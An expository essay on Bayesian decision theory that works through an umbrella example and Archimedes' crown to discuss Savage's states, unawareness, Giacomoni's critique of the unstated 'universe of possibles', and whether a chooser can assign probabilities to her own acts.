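# The observer's place in Bayesian decision models

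## What are the parts of a Bayesian decision model, and where is the person who uses it?

Bayesian decision theory describes how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. The chooser lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, rates the possible results, and picks the option whose results are best on average. When evidence arrives, she revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the eighteenth-century formula that gives the theory its name.

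The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, trace two lines of work that led to it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had shown how to infer a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to infer her valuations from her preferences among lotteries with known odds. Savage derived both from a person's ranking of her options. He proved that if the ranking obeys seven postulates, she chooses as if she had probabilities and valuations and were maximizing the probability-weighted average of those valuations.

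A Bayesian decision model describes what its user is uncertain about. Whether it also describes the user depends on which fact about her we mean.

### An umbrella

A woman about to go for a walk must decide whether to take an umbrella. She is uncertain only about whether it will rain.

A *state* is one complete description of everything relevant that she is uncertain about. Here there are two states, rain and dry, which together make up the *state space*. A *consequence* is what happens to her, such as getting wet. Her *utility* for a consequence is a number that measures how much she wants it. An *act*, in Savage's sense, is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so "leave the umbrella" assigns a soaking if it rains and a walk with nothing to carry if it stays dry. Savage counts two acts as the same act if they have the same consequence in every state.

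She thinks rain has a probability of 0.3. This is her *prior*, the probability she holds before any new evidence comes in.

| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | sheltered, encumbered: 6 | unencumbered by rain, but carrying it: 6 | 6 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 | 7 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all the states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 6 because its utility is 6 whatever the weather, so she should leave it. She would change her mind if her probability of rain rose above 0.4, where the two acts tie.

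The utilities must represent more than a ranking. If she rated carrying the umbrella at 8, she would still rank the consequences in the same order, but taking the umbrella would now have the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses its own umbrella example to show that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes which option is best, but stretching some gaps between them and not others can.

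The walker may not know what an act would lead to, because the umbrella might leak. Savage addressed the same problem in his own example, in which a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage's solution is to split the states into four, one for each combination of a good or rotten egg with a yes or no answer to that question. The walker can likewise split rain and dry according to whether the umbrella leaks. The resulting standard, as Pawitan and Lee put it, is that a state must be a description sufficient to compute the consequences of each act.

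### A forecast

Now suppose she hears a weather forecast before she goes out. The forecaster predicts rain on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. She now needs four states instead of two, one for each combination of weather and forecast, because she is also uncertain about what the forecaster will say.

| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Forecast of dry weather | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

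Each row of this table is a cell of a *partition*, a division of the state space into groups that do not overlap and together include every state. In the simplest version of Savage's account, making an observation means only learning which cell contains the true state. When she hears the forecast, she learns the cell but not which state within it is true.

She then updates by *conditioning*, which means discarding the states outside the cell and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. After a forecast of rain, her *posterior* probability of rain is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. Bayes' rule gives the same figure from the forecaster's record: (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). Leaving the umbrella is now worth about 2.3, against 6 for taking it, so she takes it. If the forecast had been for dry weather, her probability of rain would have dropped to about 0.09,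 and leaving the umbrella would have been worth 9.1.

She could have worked all this out beforehand. She had four policies: always take the umbrella (worth 6), always leave it (7), follow the forecast (8.16), or do the opposite (4.84). Following the forecast is best, and having it is worth 1.16 units of utility to her, the difference between 8.16 and the 7 she could get without it. Savage proved that a free observation can never make the best available policy worse, since a person can always ignore what she learns. His example was a shopper deciding how many pounds of grapes to buy. With four possible quantities and a taste test with five possible results, the shopper has 1,024 policies.

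In Savage's formal theory, acts and events are timeless, and the person decides "now", once and for all, on a policy that covers every contingency. The walker therefore doesn't wait for the forecast and change her mind before acting, as she would in ordinary life. In the theory, "learning" is a convenient name for a calculation that she could do before the broadcast.

Savage also noticed a case that seems to conflict with the theorem. A patient who already has the best care might refuse to find out whether his illness is fatal, because knowing would ruin the time he has left. Savage suggested that this information isn't free, since it does psychological harm, though he conceded that this reading may seem forced. If we accept it, being informed is itself one of the things that can happen to a person. The walker's forecast, by contrast, changes only her probabilities.

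### The person outside the table

The four states describe the weather and a broadcast, but not the walker. Consequences do concern her, and Savage even suggested calling them "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". But a consequence is what an act yields in a given state, and the model assigns its probabilities to the states, where she does not appear. Her only connection to the states is that she wrote the list of them, holds the probabilities and chooses a row of the first table.

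Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, divide Savage's system into states, consequences, acts and a preference relation over the acts. The preference relation represents the agent. In a table with a row for each act and a column for each state, it ranks whole rows, and nothing in any column records which row the agent will pick.

The probabilities in the model express its user's own uncertainty. Pawitan and Lee point out that Savage's theory applies unchanged to a horse race that has already finished, provided the bettor hasn't heard the result. The result is already fixed, so the only uncertainty is the bettor's, and another reasonable person with the same evidence could have different probabilities. Savage held that, strictly speaking, none of a person's probabilities is unknown to her, and that she can determine one only by questioning herself.

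Questioning a person about her opinions can reveal that they conflict. Savage imagined someone who considers all 32 sequences of five coin tosses equally likely, but who also thinks that four or five heads in the five tosses is more likely than heads on the first two. The first opinion implies a probability of 6/32 for four or five heads and 8/32 for heads on the first two, which contradicts the second opinion. The theory reveals the conflict but does not determine which opinion to drop. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) stresses that much of the work of resolving such conflicts happens outside the formal model. On his reading, Savage assumed that a person had already made her snap judgments consistent before the axioms could reasonably apply to her.

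Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, observe that choices do not come with a list of states attached. Someone deciding whether to buy shares has to ask in what circumstances buying would turn out better than not buying, and she builds her states from the answers. They find this idea already in Savage's discussion of the egg, and complain that later theory came to treat the states as given. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, asks whether people face states of nature or create them, and treats this as a question about scientific method. If people create them, an outside scientist cannot simply observe the states as she can observe prices. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the problem at hand to a gambler's problem in a pure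 game of chance. Somebody has to draw that analogy, and it may be good or bad.

This arrangement goes back to Savage's definitions. He defined the *world* as "the object about which the person is concerned" and a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A state must therefore describe everything about the object that is relevant to the person, but it need not describe the person herself.

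Savage's definition allows a person to be concerned about herself. The patient's illness is a fact about the patient, and it can differ from one state to another. Savage's sample worlds range from a single egg to the entire past, present and future history of the universe, which would presumably include whoever was thinking about it. His most serious objection to that last choice was that it was vague. The states can therefore include facts about the walker's body, her health or her bank balance. But the definition also gives her the role of the person who is concerned, and the formalism has no place in the states for whoever has that role.

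### Five senses of "the observer's place"

The question of whether the observer has a place in the model could therefore be about her choice, her location, her information, her own probabilities and model, or the limits of what she has thought of. Each has to be modeled differently, and a model that includes one may not include the others.

Whether the person carries an umbrella today is as much a fact as whether it rains, and a neighbour could bet on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from one large set of possibilities, each of which fixes an act, a state and an outcome, so the set covers what she does as well as the weather. It reserves the word "state" for things outside her control. Savage's theory does not place its states within a larger set of this kind. *States and Eventualities* identifies an assumption behind this, that a state is implicitly independent of the process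 by which anyone observes the person's preferences. Philosophers also disagree about whether she can sensibly assign probabilities to her own options while she is still deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that she can.

Suppose the person using the model knows that Monday is wet and Tuesday is dry, but wakes from a long sleep unsure which day it is. She has a complete description of the weather and still doesn't know whether to take the umbrella. Savage's events can't represent her uncertainty because they are timeless. "It rains on Monday" is an event in his sense, but "it is raining today" is not until someone specifies which day today is. She lacks a *self-locating belief*, a belief about who, where or when one is. Representing such a belief requires adding a person and a time to the description of the world.

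The partition in the forecast table shows what she could learn. It groups the states, but the states themselves don't describe it. Each of the four states specifies what the forecaster announced without specifying whether she was listening. This may not affect her own decision. But a friend who wonders whether she knows that rain is coming needs states that specify what she knows. The game theorist Robert Aumann's account of knowledge is meant to supply them.

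The states also leave out her 0.3 probability of rain. One might try to include it by making her uncertain about it. Suppose she gives even odds to the right figure being 0.2 or 0.4. The average is still 0.3 and leaving the umbrella is still worth 7, so the extra layer changes nothing. Savage made this objection to second-order probabilities, crediting it to Max Woodbury, and added that a second layer seems to lead to a third and so on without end. The objection is a good one for her own choice about the umbrella. It has much less force when somebody else has to guess her probabilities, because for that person her number is another unknown fact about the world. Even then, adding a number to the states is a far smaller task than adding the whole model it came from.

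Finally, she may not have thought of everything. Her table has no column for a gale that would turn the umbrella inside out. This is *unawareness*, and it differs from thinking a gale very unlikely. If she had listed the gale and given it a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised that probability, as Savage noted of any event a person regards as virtually impossible. Because she has never conceived of the gale, she has assigned it no probability and cannot condition on it. The rule for conditioning has no step for adding a column. Savage wanted people to apply his theory to deliberately limited "small worlds", and he admitted he could give no complete rules for choosing them.

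## What is the claim that the universe of possibilities goes unstated, and does it hold?

The walker's table has two columns because she thought of two kinds of weather. Every probability in it depends on that list, yet no symbol in the calculation stands for the list. In *Constructing New Representations and the Implications for Decision Making Theory*, Giacomoni (2019) argues that this omission is a flaw in Bayesian decision theory as a whole. He calls the state space the "universe of possibles" or the "reference universe". He is interested in innovation, where people come to consider possibilities that were in nobody's universe before. He objects that the theory treats its universe as permanently settled, so the universe is never written as a condition. His counterexample is Archimedes and the king's crown.

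### Seven steps from Jaynes

Giacomoni takes his version of the theory from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, whose *Probability Theory* (2003) treats probability as the way to reason when information is too incomplete for deduction. The crown can serve as an example: Hiero II, king of Syracuse, ordered a crown of solid gold, suspected the goldsmith of replacing some of the gold with silver, and asked Archimedes to find out. Giacomoni gives no weights or probabilities, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the crown weighs 1,000 g and either is pure gold or contains 300 g of silver. Jaynes's procedure, as Giacomoni reports it, is then as follows.

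1. List the possible states of nature, θ. Here they are "gold" and "fraud".
2. Give each state a prior probability, p(θ | I). The letter I stands for background information, meaning whatever one knows before taking any measurement. Suppose Hiero gives fraud a probability of 0.4.
3. Give each possible observation E a probability in each state, p(E | θ). This number is the *likelihood*, and it expresses what one knows about the measuring process. Suppose Archimedes has a balance that gives the wrong verdict, level for tipped or tipped for level, one time in a hundred.
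4. Make the observation and use Bayes' rule to get the posterior, p(θ | E, I).
5. List the possible decisions, D. Hiero can accuse the goldsmith or pay him.
6. Assign a loss, L(D | θ), to each decision in each state. Say that accusing an honest man costs 10, paying a cheat costs 3, and a correct decision costs nothing.
7. Make the decision with the smallest expected loss. With these losses, Hiero should accuse the goldsmith if his probability of fraud is above 10/13, or about 0.77.

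This is the calculation the walker made with her forecast, except that it uses losses instead of utilities. Suppose Archimedes hangs the crown from one arm of the balance and 1,000 g of pure gold from the other. The balance should stay level whether or not the goldsmith cheated, so a level balance has a likelihood of 0.99 in both states, and Hiero's probability of fraud stays at 0.4. The expected loss is 6 for accusing the goldsmith and 1.2 for paying him, so Hiero pays.

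Giacomoni objects to what these formulas put after the vertical bar. The background information I appears there in steps 2 and 4 but not in step 3, and the universe appears in none of them. He calls this gap an "information asymmetry", which in economics means that one party to a deal knows more than the other. He proposes adding U, with a subscript for each universe, so that the likelihood becomes p(E | θ, U), the posterior p(θ | E, I, U), and the loss L(D | θ, U).

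The missing I in step 3 turns out to be shorthand. Giacomoni goes on to display Bayes' rule itself, which in standard notation is

p(θ | E, I) p(E | I) = p(θ | I) p(E | θ, I).

The likelihood on the right side of the equation is already conditional on I, and the equation would not hold in general otherwise. Any assumption can be part of I. Archimedes assumes that his balance is wrong one time in a hundred, that the lump of gold really is gold, and that he is weighing in air. If "in air" belongs to I, then p(E | θ, I) is already the likelihood that Giacomoni wants to write with a U. The extra letter is useful in practice because people question an assumption more readily when it has its own symbol, but it doesn't correct any error in the theory.

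### Air and water

An object in a fluid seems lighter by the weight of the fluid it pushes aside. Gold has a density of 19.3 g per cubic centimetre and silver 10.5, so 1,000 g of pure gold takes up 51.8 cubic centimetres. The fraudulent crown takes up 64.8, of which 36.3 is gold and 28.6 is silver (the total differs slightly because of rounding). A cubic centimetre of water weighs about a gram, so under water the pure gold seems to weigh 948.2 g and the crown 935.2 g, and the 13 g difference tips the balance. Air is a fluid too, but it is so thin that the same difference in volume changes the apparent weight by less than two hundredths of a gram, far too little for an ordinary balance to show.

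In the traditional story, which Giacomoni takes from the Roman architect Vitruvius, Archimedes didn't weigh anything under water. He took a lump of gold and a lump of silver, each as heavy as the crown, lowered each object into a full vessel and measured the overflow. With the figures above, the gold would spill 51.8 cubic centimetres, the crown 64.8 and the silver 95.2. The crown's figure is 30% of the way from gold to silver, so the overflow gives the amount of silver as well as exposing the fraud. Giacomoni concedes that the experiment probably did not happen as Vitruvius told it. What he cares about is the reasoning, and he sets that out for a balance, in a table that looks roughly like this:

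| Balance | In air | In water | Fluid unknown | Universe of all fluids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | equal weights | weights not necessarily equal | undecidable | equal densities |
| Tipped | unequal weights | weights not necessarily unequal | undecidable | unequal densities |

A person who has only weighed things in air takes a level balance to mean equal weights. Giacomoni argues that once she learns that the fluid matters, she cannot call that inference true or false without knowing which fluid was used. She needs a broader universe of possibilities that covers all fluids, and in it she discovers density, a property that the old universe did not contain.

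The entries for the universe of all fluids are wrong as they stand. Under water, 1,048 g of silver would balance 1,000 g of gold although their densities differ, and a large lump of gold would outweigh a small one of the same density. The entries are right if we already know that the two objects weigh the same in air, as they do in the story. A level balance under water then means that their volumes are equal, and so their densities are too. Archimedes needs to know how the objects balance both in air and under water, and step 4 of Jaynes's procedure is meant to combine such facts.

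### Bayes' rule with the fluid as a variable

The obvious repair is to split the states, as Savage did for the sixth egg. Suppose a servant does the weighing and tells Hiero whether the balance tipped, but not whether it hung in air or in water. Hiero gives each fluid a probability of 0.5 and thinks the choice of fluid was unrelated to the goldsmith's honesty.

| | Level | Tipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, in air | 0.198 | 0.002 |
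| Fraud, in water | 0.002 | 0.198 |
| Gold, in air | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| Gold, in water | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.794 | 0.206 |

If Hiero learns that the servant used air, he keeps only the two air rows, and his probability of fraud is 0.4 whatever the balance did. If he learns that the servant used water and that the balance tipped, his probability of fraud is 0.198 / 0.201, or about 0.985, and he should accuse the goldsmith. Ordinary conditioning therefore gives the right answer in both universes that Giacomoni wants to keep separate.

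It also gives an answer where his table has "undecidable". If the balance tipped and Hiero never finds out which fluid the servant used, his probability of fraud is 0.200 / 0.206, or about 0.97. If it stayed level, his probability of fraud is about 0.25. The tipped balance also raises his probability that the fluid was water from 0.5 to about 0.98. Giacomoni borrows the word "undecidable" from logic, where it describes a statement that a system of axioms can neither prove nor refute. He is right that a level balance alone neither proves nor refutes that the weights are equal. But most evidence falls short of proof, and Giacomoni quotes Jaynes as saying that probability theory is unnecessary where deduction can solve the problem.

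Giacomoni denies that the theory can do this. Probability theory, he writes, "was not intended to apply to several reference universes", and his reason is that the probability of a universe cannot exceed 1. He may be thinking that each universe has a total probability of 1 by itself, so that two of them would come to 2. Weights prevent this. For each state θ, the likelihood across several universes is

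p(E | θ) = w₁ p(E | θ, U₁) + w₂ p(E | θ, U₂) + … ,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the probabilities of the universes given θ. Within any one universe the probabilities of all the possible observations add up to 1. The weights also add up to 1, so the weighted sum does too, and it is a proper probability. The universes need not even share a list of states. If the air model and the water model had entirely different hypotheses, Hiero could label each hypothesis with the universe it came from, pool them all in one list, and weight them in the same way.

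The losses in step 6 need not change when the universe enters step 3, though he thinks it obvious that they must. In the crown problem, accusing an honest goldsmith is just as bad whether the balance hung in air or in water, and the fluid affects Hiero's decision only through the probability he assigns to fraud. In other problems the universe might affect the losses directly, and then it belongs in the description of the state, as the leak in the walker's umbrella does.

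Part of the problem is that Giacomoni uses "universe" in more than one sense. When he complains that the theory leaves the universe unwritten, he means Savage's world and the full set of its states. That set has a probability of 1, so conditioning on it changes no other probability, and the formulas can omit it without harm. In his rewritten formulas, U stands for either air or water. Conditioning on air can change the numbers, but air is only part of a larger set of states that also contains water, and the theory has always allowed conditioning on part of the set.

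Giacomoni suggests that probabilities over several universes might need complex numbers, and he leaves the idea for later work. Real numbers between 0 and 1 are enough for universes the decision-maker already knows about. Giacomoni (2024) returned to the subject in *A Blind Spot in the Reframing of a Universe of Possibles*, whose subtitle gives the aim as "towards a suitable model" for decision theory and AI.

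### The copy of the old universe

Giacomoni also argues that when a person reframes a problem, she keeps her old picture of the world in memory and forms a new one that includes it, so the new universe contains a copy of the entire old universe. He thinks that making this copy takes a different kind of identity from the one people use to sort things within a universe.

The ordinary kind is an *equivalence relation*. It is *reflexive* (everything stands in the relation to itself), *symmetric* (if a stands in it to b, then b stands in it to a) and *transitive* (if a stands in it to b and b to c, then a stands in it to c). "Weighs the same as" is an example. Any equivalence relation divides a set into cells, producing a partition like the one in the walker's forecast table. Giacomoni claims that copying a whole universe requires a "non-reflexive" identity relation, which draws on knowledge that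 the old way of sorting had set aside as irrelevant.

We can check this with the crown example, where the old universe has two states, gold and fraud. The new universe has four, because each of the two can go with air or with water. A function copies the old universe into the new one by sending gold to gold-in-air and fraud to fraud-in-air. Since the function links two different sets, the question of whether it relates things to themselves does not come up. Each of the four new states is still identical to itself. Giacomoni mentions in a footnote that mathematicians routinely make such copies, and his examples include the Cartesian product, the set of all pairs that take one item from each of two sets. Pairing the old states with the fluids is a Cartesian product, and it uses only ordinary identity.

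The enlarged universe contains a copy of the smaller universe that came before it, but Giacomoni says it contains a copy of "itself", which seems to be how he arrives at the unusual relation. Whether a set can contain a complete copy of itself is a different problem. He calls the relation reflexive in one paragraph and non-reflexive shortly afterwards, apparently because he also uses "reflexive" for thought that takes itself as its object. He never specifies which things the relation holds between, so there is no theorem about it to check. His claim that reframing adds a dimension to what a person knows is easier to accept, since a state that used to have one coordinate, the metal, now has a second, the fluid.

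Giacomoni's proposal about logic has a similar difficulty. The *law of the excluded middle* holds that for any statement, either it or its negation is true. Giacomoni states the law in terms of sets, so that whatever is not in one part of the universe must be in the rest of it. He argues that a person who is reframing has to give up the law for a while, since something new may belong neither to the part nor to the rest. Fraud-in-water is in neither half of the old universe, which held only gold-in-air and fraud-in-air, but it falls on one side or the other of every division of the new universe. The law therefore holds both before and after the change, and only the set being divided is different.

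Giacomoni links his proposal to intuitionism, the school of mathematics founded by L. E. J. Brouwer, which rejects the excluded middle as a general law. The link may have some merit. In the semantics that Saul Kripke gave for intuitionistic logic in the 1960s, a statement can be unestablished today and established later, and its negation holds only if no later stage of knowledge would establish the statement. So neither need hold at an early stage. This is a reasonable picture of someone who is still learning, and one could try to put probabilities on it, though Giacomoni doesn't and the crown problem doesn't require it.

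Giacomoni also holds that reframing is irreversible, since erasing the new memory would also erase the copy of the old one it contains. But by his own description, the person had already stored the old picture separately, and that original would survive. Reframing can also be reversed in the probability model. If Hiero conditions on air, he recovers his old two-state model, with fraud at 0.4. The claim is plausible as a point about psychology, because Hiero cannot return to never having thought of water. Giacomoni then compares reframing to a rise in entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, but he calculates no entropy for any example, so the comparison remains an analogy.

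### A variable nobody has thought of

A stronger argument doesn't depend on the proposals about identity and logic. The four-state table worked because it already had rows for water. Suppose instead that an assistant to Archimedes has never considered that the fluid might matter. By chance he weighs the crown against the gold in a bath, and the balance tips. The only likelihoods he has are for air, where a tipped balance has a probability of 0.01 whether or not the crown is pure gold, so his probability of fraud stays at 0.4.

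He tries nine more times and the balance tips every time. If the errors are independent, his model gives this run of results a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, whichever state is true. The two likelihoods remain equal, so the probability of fraud stays at 0.4. A more cautious assistant, who had started out unsure how reliable the balance was, would conclude that it was broken. He would still learn nothing about whether the goldsmith committed fraud, even though he has seen the decisive evidence.

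The tiny probability is a warning that something is wrong with the model, and a sensible person would stop and think. But conditioning cannot add "in water" to his list, just as it could not add the gale to the walker's. Giacomoni quotes Jaynes as saying that new data cannot lead us out of our old ideas if we insist on analyzing the data in terms of those ideas.

When Archimedes does think of the fluid, he needs numbers that his earlier model did not contain, namely a probability for each fluid and a likelihood for each metal in each fluid. In the table above, the rows for fraud still add up to 0.4 and the rows for gold to 0.6, so he has kept his earlier opinion about the goldsmith. But the 0.5 for water came from his guess about the servant, and the 0.99 for a tipped balance came from physics. Giacomoni insists that reframing is more than adding hypotheses and redistributing probability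 so that the total stays at 1. If he means that the old probabilities don't determine the redistribution, he is right, but the table shows that one is possible. Philosophers have tried to say what else should guide a person whose awareness is growing, and Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, treat reasoning with unknown possibilities as a subject in its own right.

This makes the crown a weaker counterexample than Giacomoni intends. He defines a counterexample as a repeatable experiment that contradicts a theory. Before Archimedes thought of water, Hiero should have kept his probability of fraud at 0.4 according to the theory, and that was good advice given the evidence he had. Giacomoni says that the problem had no solution at that stage and that even operations research, the mathematics of optimizing decisions, would have failed. That would contradict the theory only if it were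 presented as a way to generate hypotheses. Giacomoni himself quotes Harry Markowitz, who explicitly limited his 1952 theory of how to choose an investment portfolio. Markowitz split the task into forming beliefs about the available securities and choosing a portfolio based on those beliefs, and he said that his paper dealt only with the choice.

The crown example also shows a limit of Giacomoni's remedy. At his most careful, he uses "universe" for whatever people hold to be universal given what they currently know, and he compares this to patent law, which judges whether an invention is new against everything already available to the public. A universe in this sense belongs to the observer, since it depends on what she has thought of so far. Giacomoni wants her to write it into her formulas. But the assistant who knows only air has no reason to write "in air" after the conditioning bar until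 he thinks of weighing the crown in something else. He could write a U that stands for everything he takes for granted, but Jaynes's I already does that, and he wouldn't learn from either letter that the fluid was among those things.

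## Why did Savage keep the choice itself out of the states?

The walker can split her states to cover the forecast, a leak in the umbrella or anything else she is unsure of, except her own choice. She may be unsure whether she will take the umbrella, but Savage's theory doesn't let her split the states according to what she does. He counts every function from states to consequences as an act, so there are always more acts than states, too many for each act to have its own state.

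### More acts than states

Suppose the walker cares only about whether she is soaked or comfortable. With two kinds of weather and two consequences, there are four acts. Taking the umbrella (A) leaves her comfortable in any weather, and leaving it behind (B) gets her soaked only in rain. Savage also counts an act that soaks her only in dry weather (C) and one that soaks her in any weather (D), though to perform either she would need some way to get soaked when it isn't raining.

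If each state records her act as well as the weather, there are eight states. An act is a function on the states, so adding states also adds acts. There are now 2⁸ = 256 acts, since each act assigns one of two consequences to each of the eight states, but the states record only four of them. If she adds states for all 256, she has 512 states and 2⁵¹² acts, a number with 155 digits.

Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no set of states, however large, can record every act. We can define an act that yields, in each state, the opposite of the consequence that the act recorded there would yield. This new act differs from every recorded act, so no state records it.

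| State | What the recorded act yields | What the diagonal act yields |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, A | comfortable | soaked |
| Dry, A | comfortable | soaked |
| Rain, B | soaked | comfortable |
| Dry, B | comfortable | soaked |
| Rain, C | comfortable | soaked |
| Dry, C | soaked | comfortable |
| Rain, D | soaked | comfortable |
| Dry, D | soaked | comfortable |

The last column assigns a consequence to every state, so it is an act by Savage's definition. It differs from A in the states that record A, and likewise for B, C and D, so it is none of these four acts. In general, let c(s) be the act recorded in state s, and let d be an act whose consequence in each state s differs from the consequence of c(s) there. If some state t recorded d, the consequence of d in t would differ from itself, so no state records d. The argument requires at least two consequences, but it works for any number of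 states, including infinitely many.

The entries are also odd because the top line gives the result of performing the diagonal act in a state where the walker doesn't perform it, but takes the umbrella. Even an ordinary act like leaving the umbrella would now need a consequence in states where she takes it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* criticizes Savage's theory for requiring a person to rank acts she considers impossible, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

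The original two states do not have this problem. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, reports a construction by Peter Fishburn that reverses Savage's definition by treating a state as a function from acts to consequences. "Rain" is then the state in which she would be soaked if she left the umbrella and comfortable if she took it. The state specifies what each act would lead to but not which act she performs.

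Restricting the available acts avoids the diagonal argument. If the walker's only acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it, four states can record both the weather and her choice, and the diagonal act is not one of her options. Robert Aumann's models of games, whose states include the players' acts, also give each player a fixed list of acts.

This restriction would weaken Savage's axioms, because he uses the extra acts to derive probabilities from preferences. His second postulate, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, changing those shared consequences doesn't change how the acts rank. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with a race between horses A, B and C. Someone who prefers $100 if A wins to $100 if B wins must also prefer $100 if A or C wins to $100 if B or C wins, because C adds the same amount to both bets. The principle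 compares four bets, and it has little force if some of them are unavailable. The third postulate uses constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state, to rank consequences. Without such acts, the preferences contain much less information. If we know that the walker's utilities are those in her original table, we can infer from her preference for leaving the umbrella only that her probability of rain is below 0.4. Savage needed many more comparisons to get exactly 0.3.

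Blume and colleagues restrict the acts to programs that a person could write down, built from simple choices and tests, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, otherwise buy Google". They still prove a representation theorem, with different axioms. Their acts keep much of what the sure-thing principle requires, because a person can compare "if t then a, otherwise c" with "if t then b, otherwise c". But even this restriction leaves too many programs for the states to record which one the person chose. One test and two simple choices allow four programs that behave differently. Recording which of the four she chose takes two more yes-or-no tests, but three tests allow 256 programs.

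### Betting on one's own choice

Once the walker has a fixed list of acts, she could treat "I take the umbrella" as an event like "it rains" and give it a probability. Spohn and Levi think she shouldn't do so while she is deciding.

Spohn holds that an adequate decision model assigns no subjective probabilities to acts, meaning things the model treats as entirely under the person's control. One of his reasons is that these probabilities would be useless. The walker compares 7 with 6 and leaves the umbrella, and she would do the same whether she had thought herself 90% or 10% likely to leave it. Nobody could work out that probability from her choices or preferences.

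His other reason concerns bets. If she will pay up to 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, her *betting rate* for rain, the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, is 0.3, and we can treat that as her probability. Suppose we now offer her bets on her taking the umbrella, with the amounts in units of utility. Without a bet, taking it is worth 6 to her and leaving it is worth 7. If a bet costs 4 and pays 6, she gains 2 by buying it and taking the umbrella, which brings her total to 8, so she does both. If it costs 1 and pays 1.5, she would end up with only 6.5, so she refuses it and leaves the umbrella. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, but her decision depends on the net gain, so there is no betting rate to treat as her probability. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument with a similar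 pair of bets.

Spohn also rules out unconditional probabilities for events that depend on what she does, because they would commit her to probabilities for her own acts. Her probability of getting soaked is 0.3 if she leaves the umbrella and 0 if she takes it, so an overall probability of 0.15 would imply a probability of 0.5 that she leaves it. Spohn recognizes that people say things like "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter". He takes this to be a prediction that certain circumstances, such as a warm day or a large enough bribe, are unlikely, and he thinks the remark is out of place once the speaker has to decide what to wear.

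Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes two theses. The weak one is that a person who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. The strong one is that she should assign her options no probabilities at all. He argues from the weak thesis to the strong one using another bet, in which the walker can pay a price p to receive 1 if she leaves the umbrella.

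| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Leave umbrella | 8 − p | 7 |
| Take umbrella | 6 − p | 6 |

At any price below 1, her best option is to buy the bet and leave the umbrella. At a price of exactly 1, this still ties for best. Her betting rate for leaving the umbrella is therefore 1. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will leave it, so taking it is not a serious possibility and, by the weak thesis, not an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision. The rule "choose the best option" would then exclude nothing, since only the best options would remain. Levi concludes that she should have no such probabilities.

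Itzhak Gilboa gives a related warning in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are rational and identical, each could reason that the other will choose as she does, so the real choice is between both cooperating and both defecting, and she should cooperate. Gilboa argues that, whether or not this reasoning is right, it points to a possible inconsistency in the standard ways of formalizing knowledge and decision, and that a formal account of choice should not assume that a person knows her own choice.

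Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a principle of acyclicity for choices, modeled on the principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to block the logical paradoxes. He derives from it the views of Levi and Spohn about predicting one's own choices. His ban is more general than the one the diagonal argument supports, since that argument causes no trouble for a person with a fixed list of acts.

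### Objections to the gap

Rabinowicz thinks both betting arguments fail. Spohn's walker buys the bet on taking the umbrella because she is sure she will then take it. But the bet only makes taking it the best option, so she must also be sure she will choose the best option. Anyone who is sure of that and can work out which option is best would be certain of her choice, which the weak thesis rules out.

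Levi's argument shows that the walker is willing to leave the umbrella and buy the bet. Rabinowicz replies that she may still be unwilling to buy the bet considered by itself. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but who won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that the walker chooses the act and the bet together, so she cannot have such doubts. He says that if she could choose only the bet, she would be predicting her behavior and no longer deliberating about it.

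Levi's answer saves his calculation, but it weakens the link between the betting rate and her beliefs. She pays the full price because she can make sure she wins. A bet on rain measures her belief because she can't make it rain, while a bet on her own act gives her a new reason to perform it. So the arguments show that bets are a poor measure of what she expects herself to do, but she might still expect something. Levi concedes that a person could coherently have probabilities for their own acts, but he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

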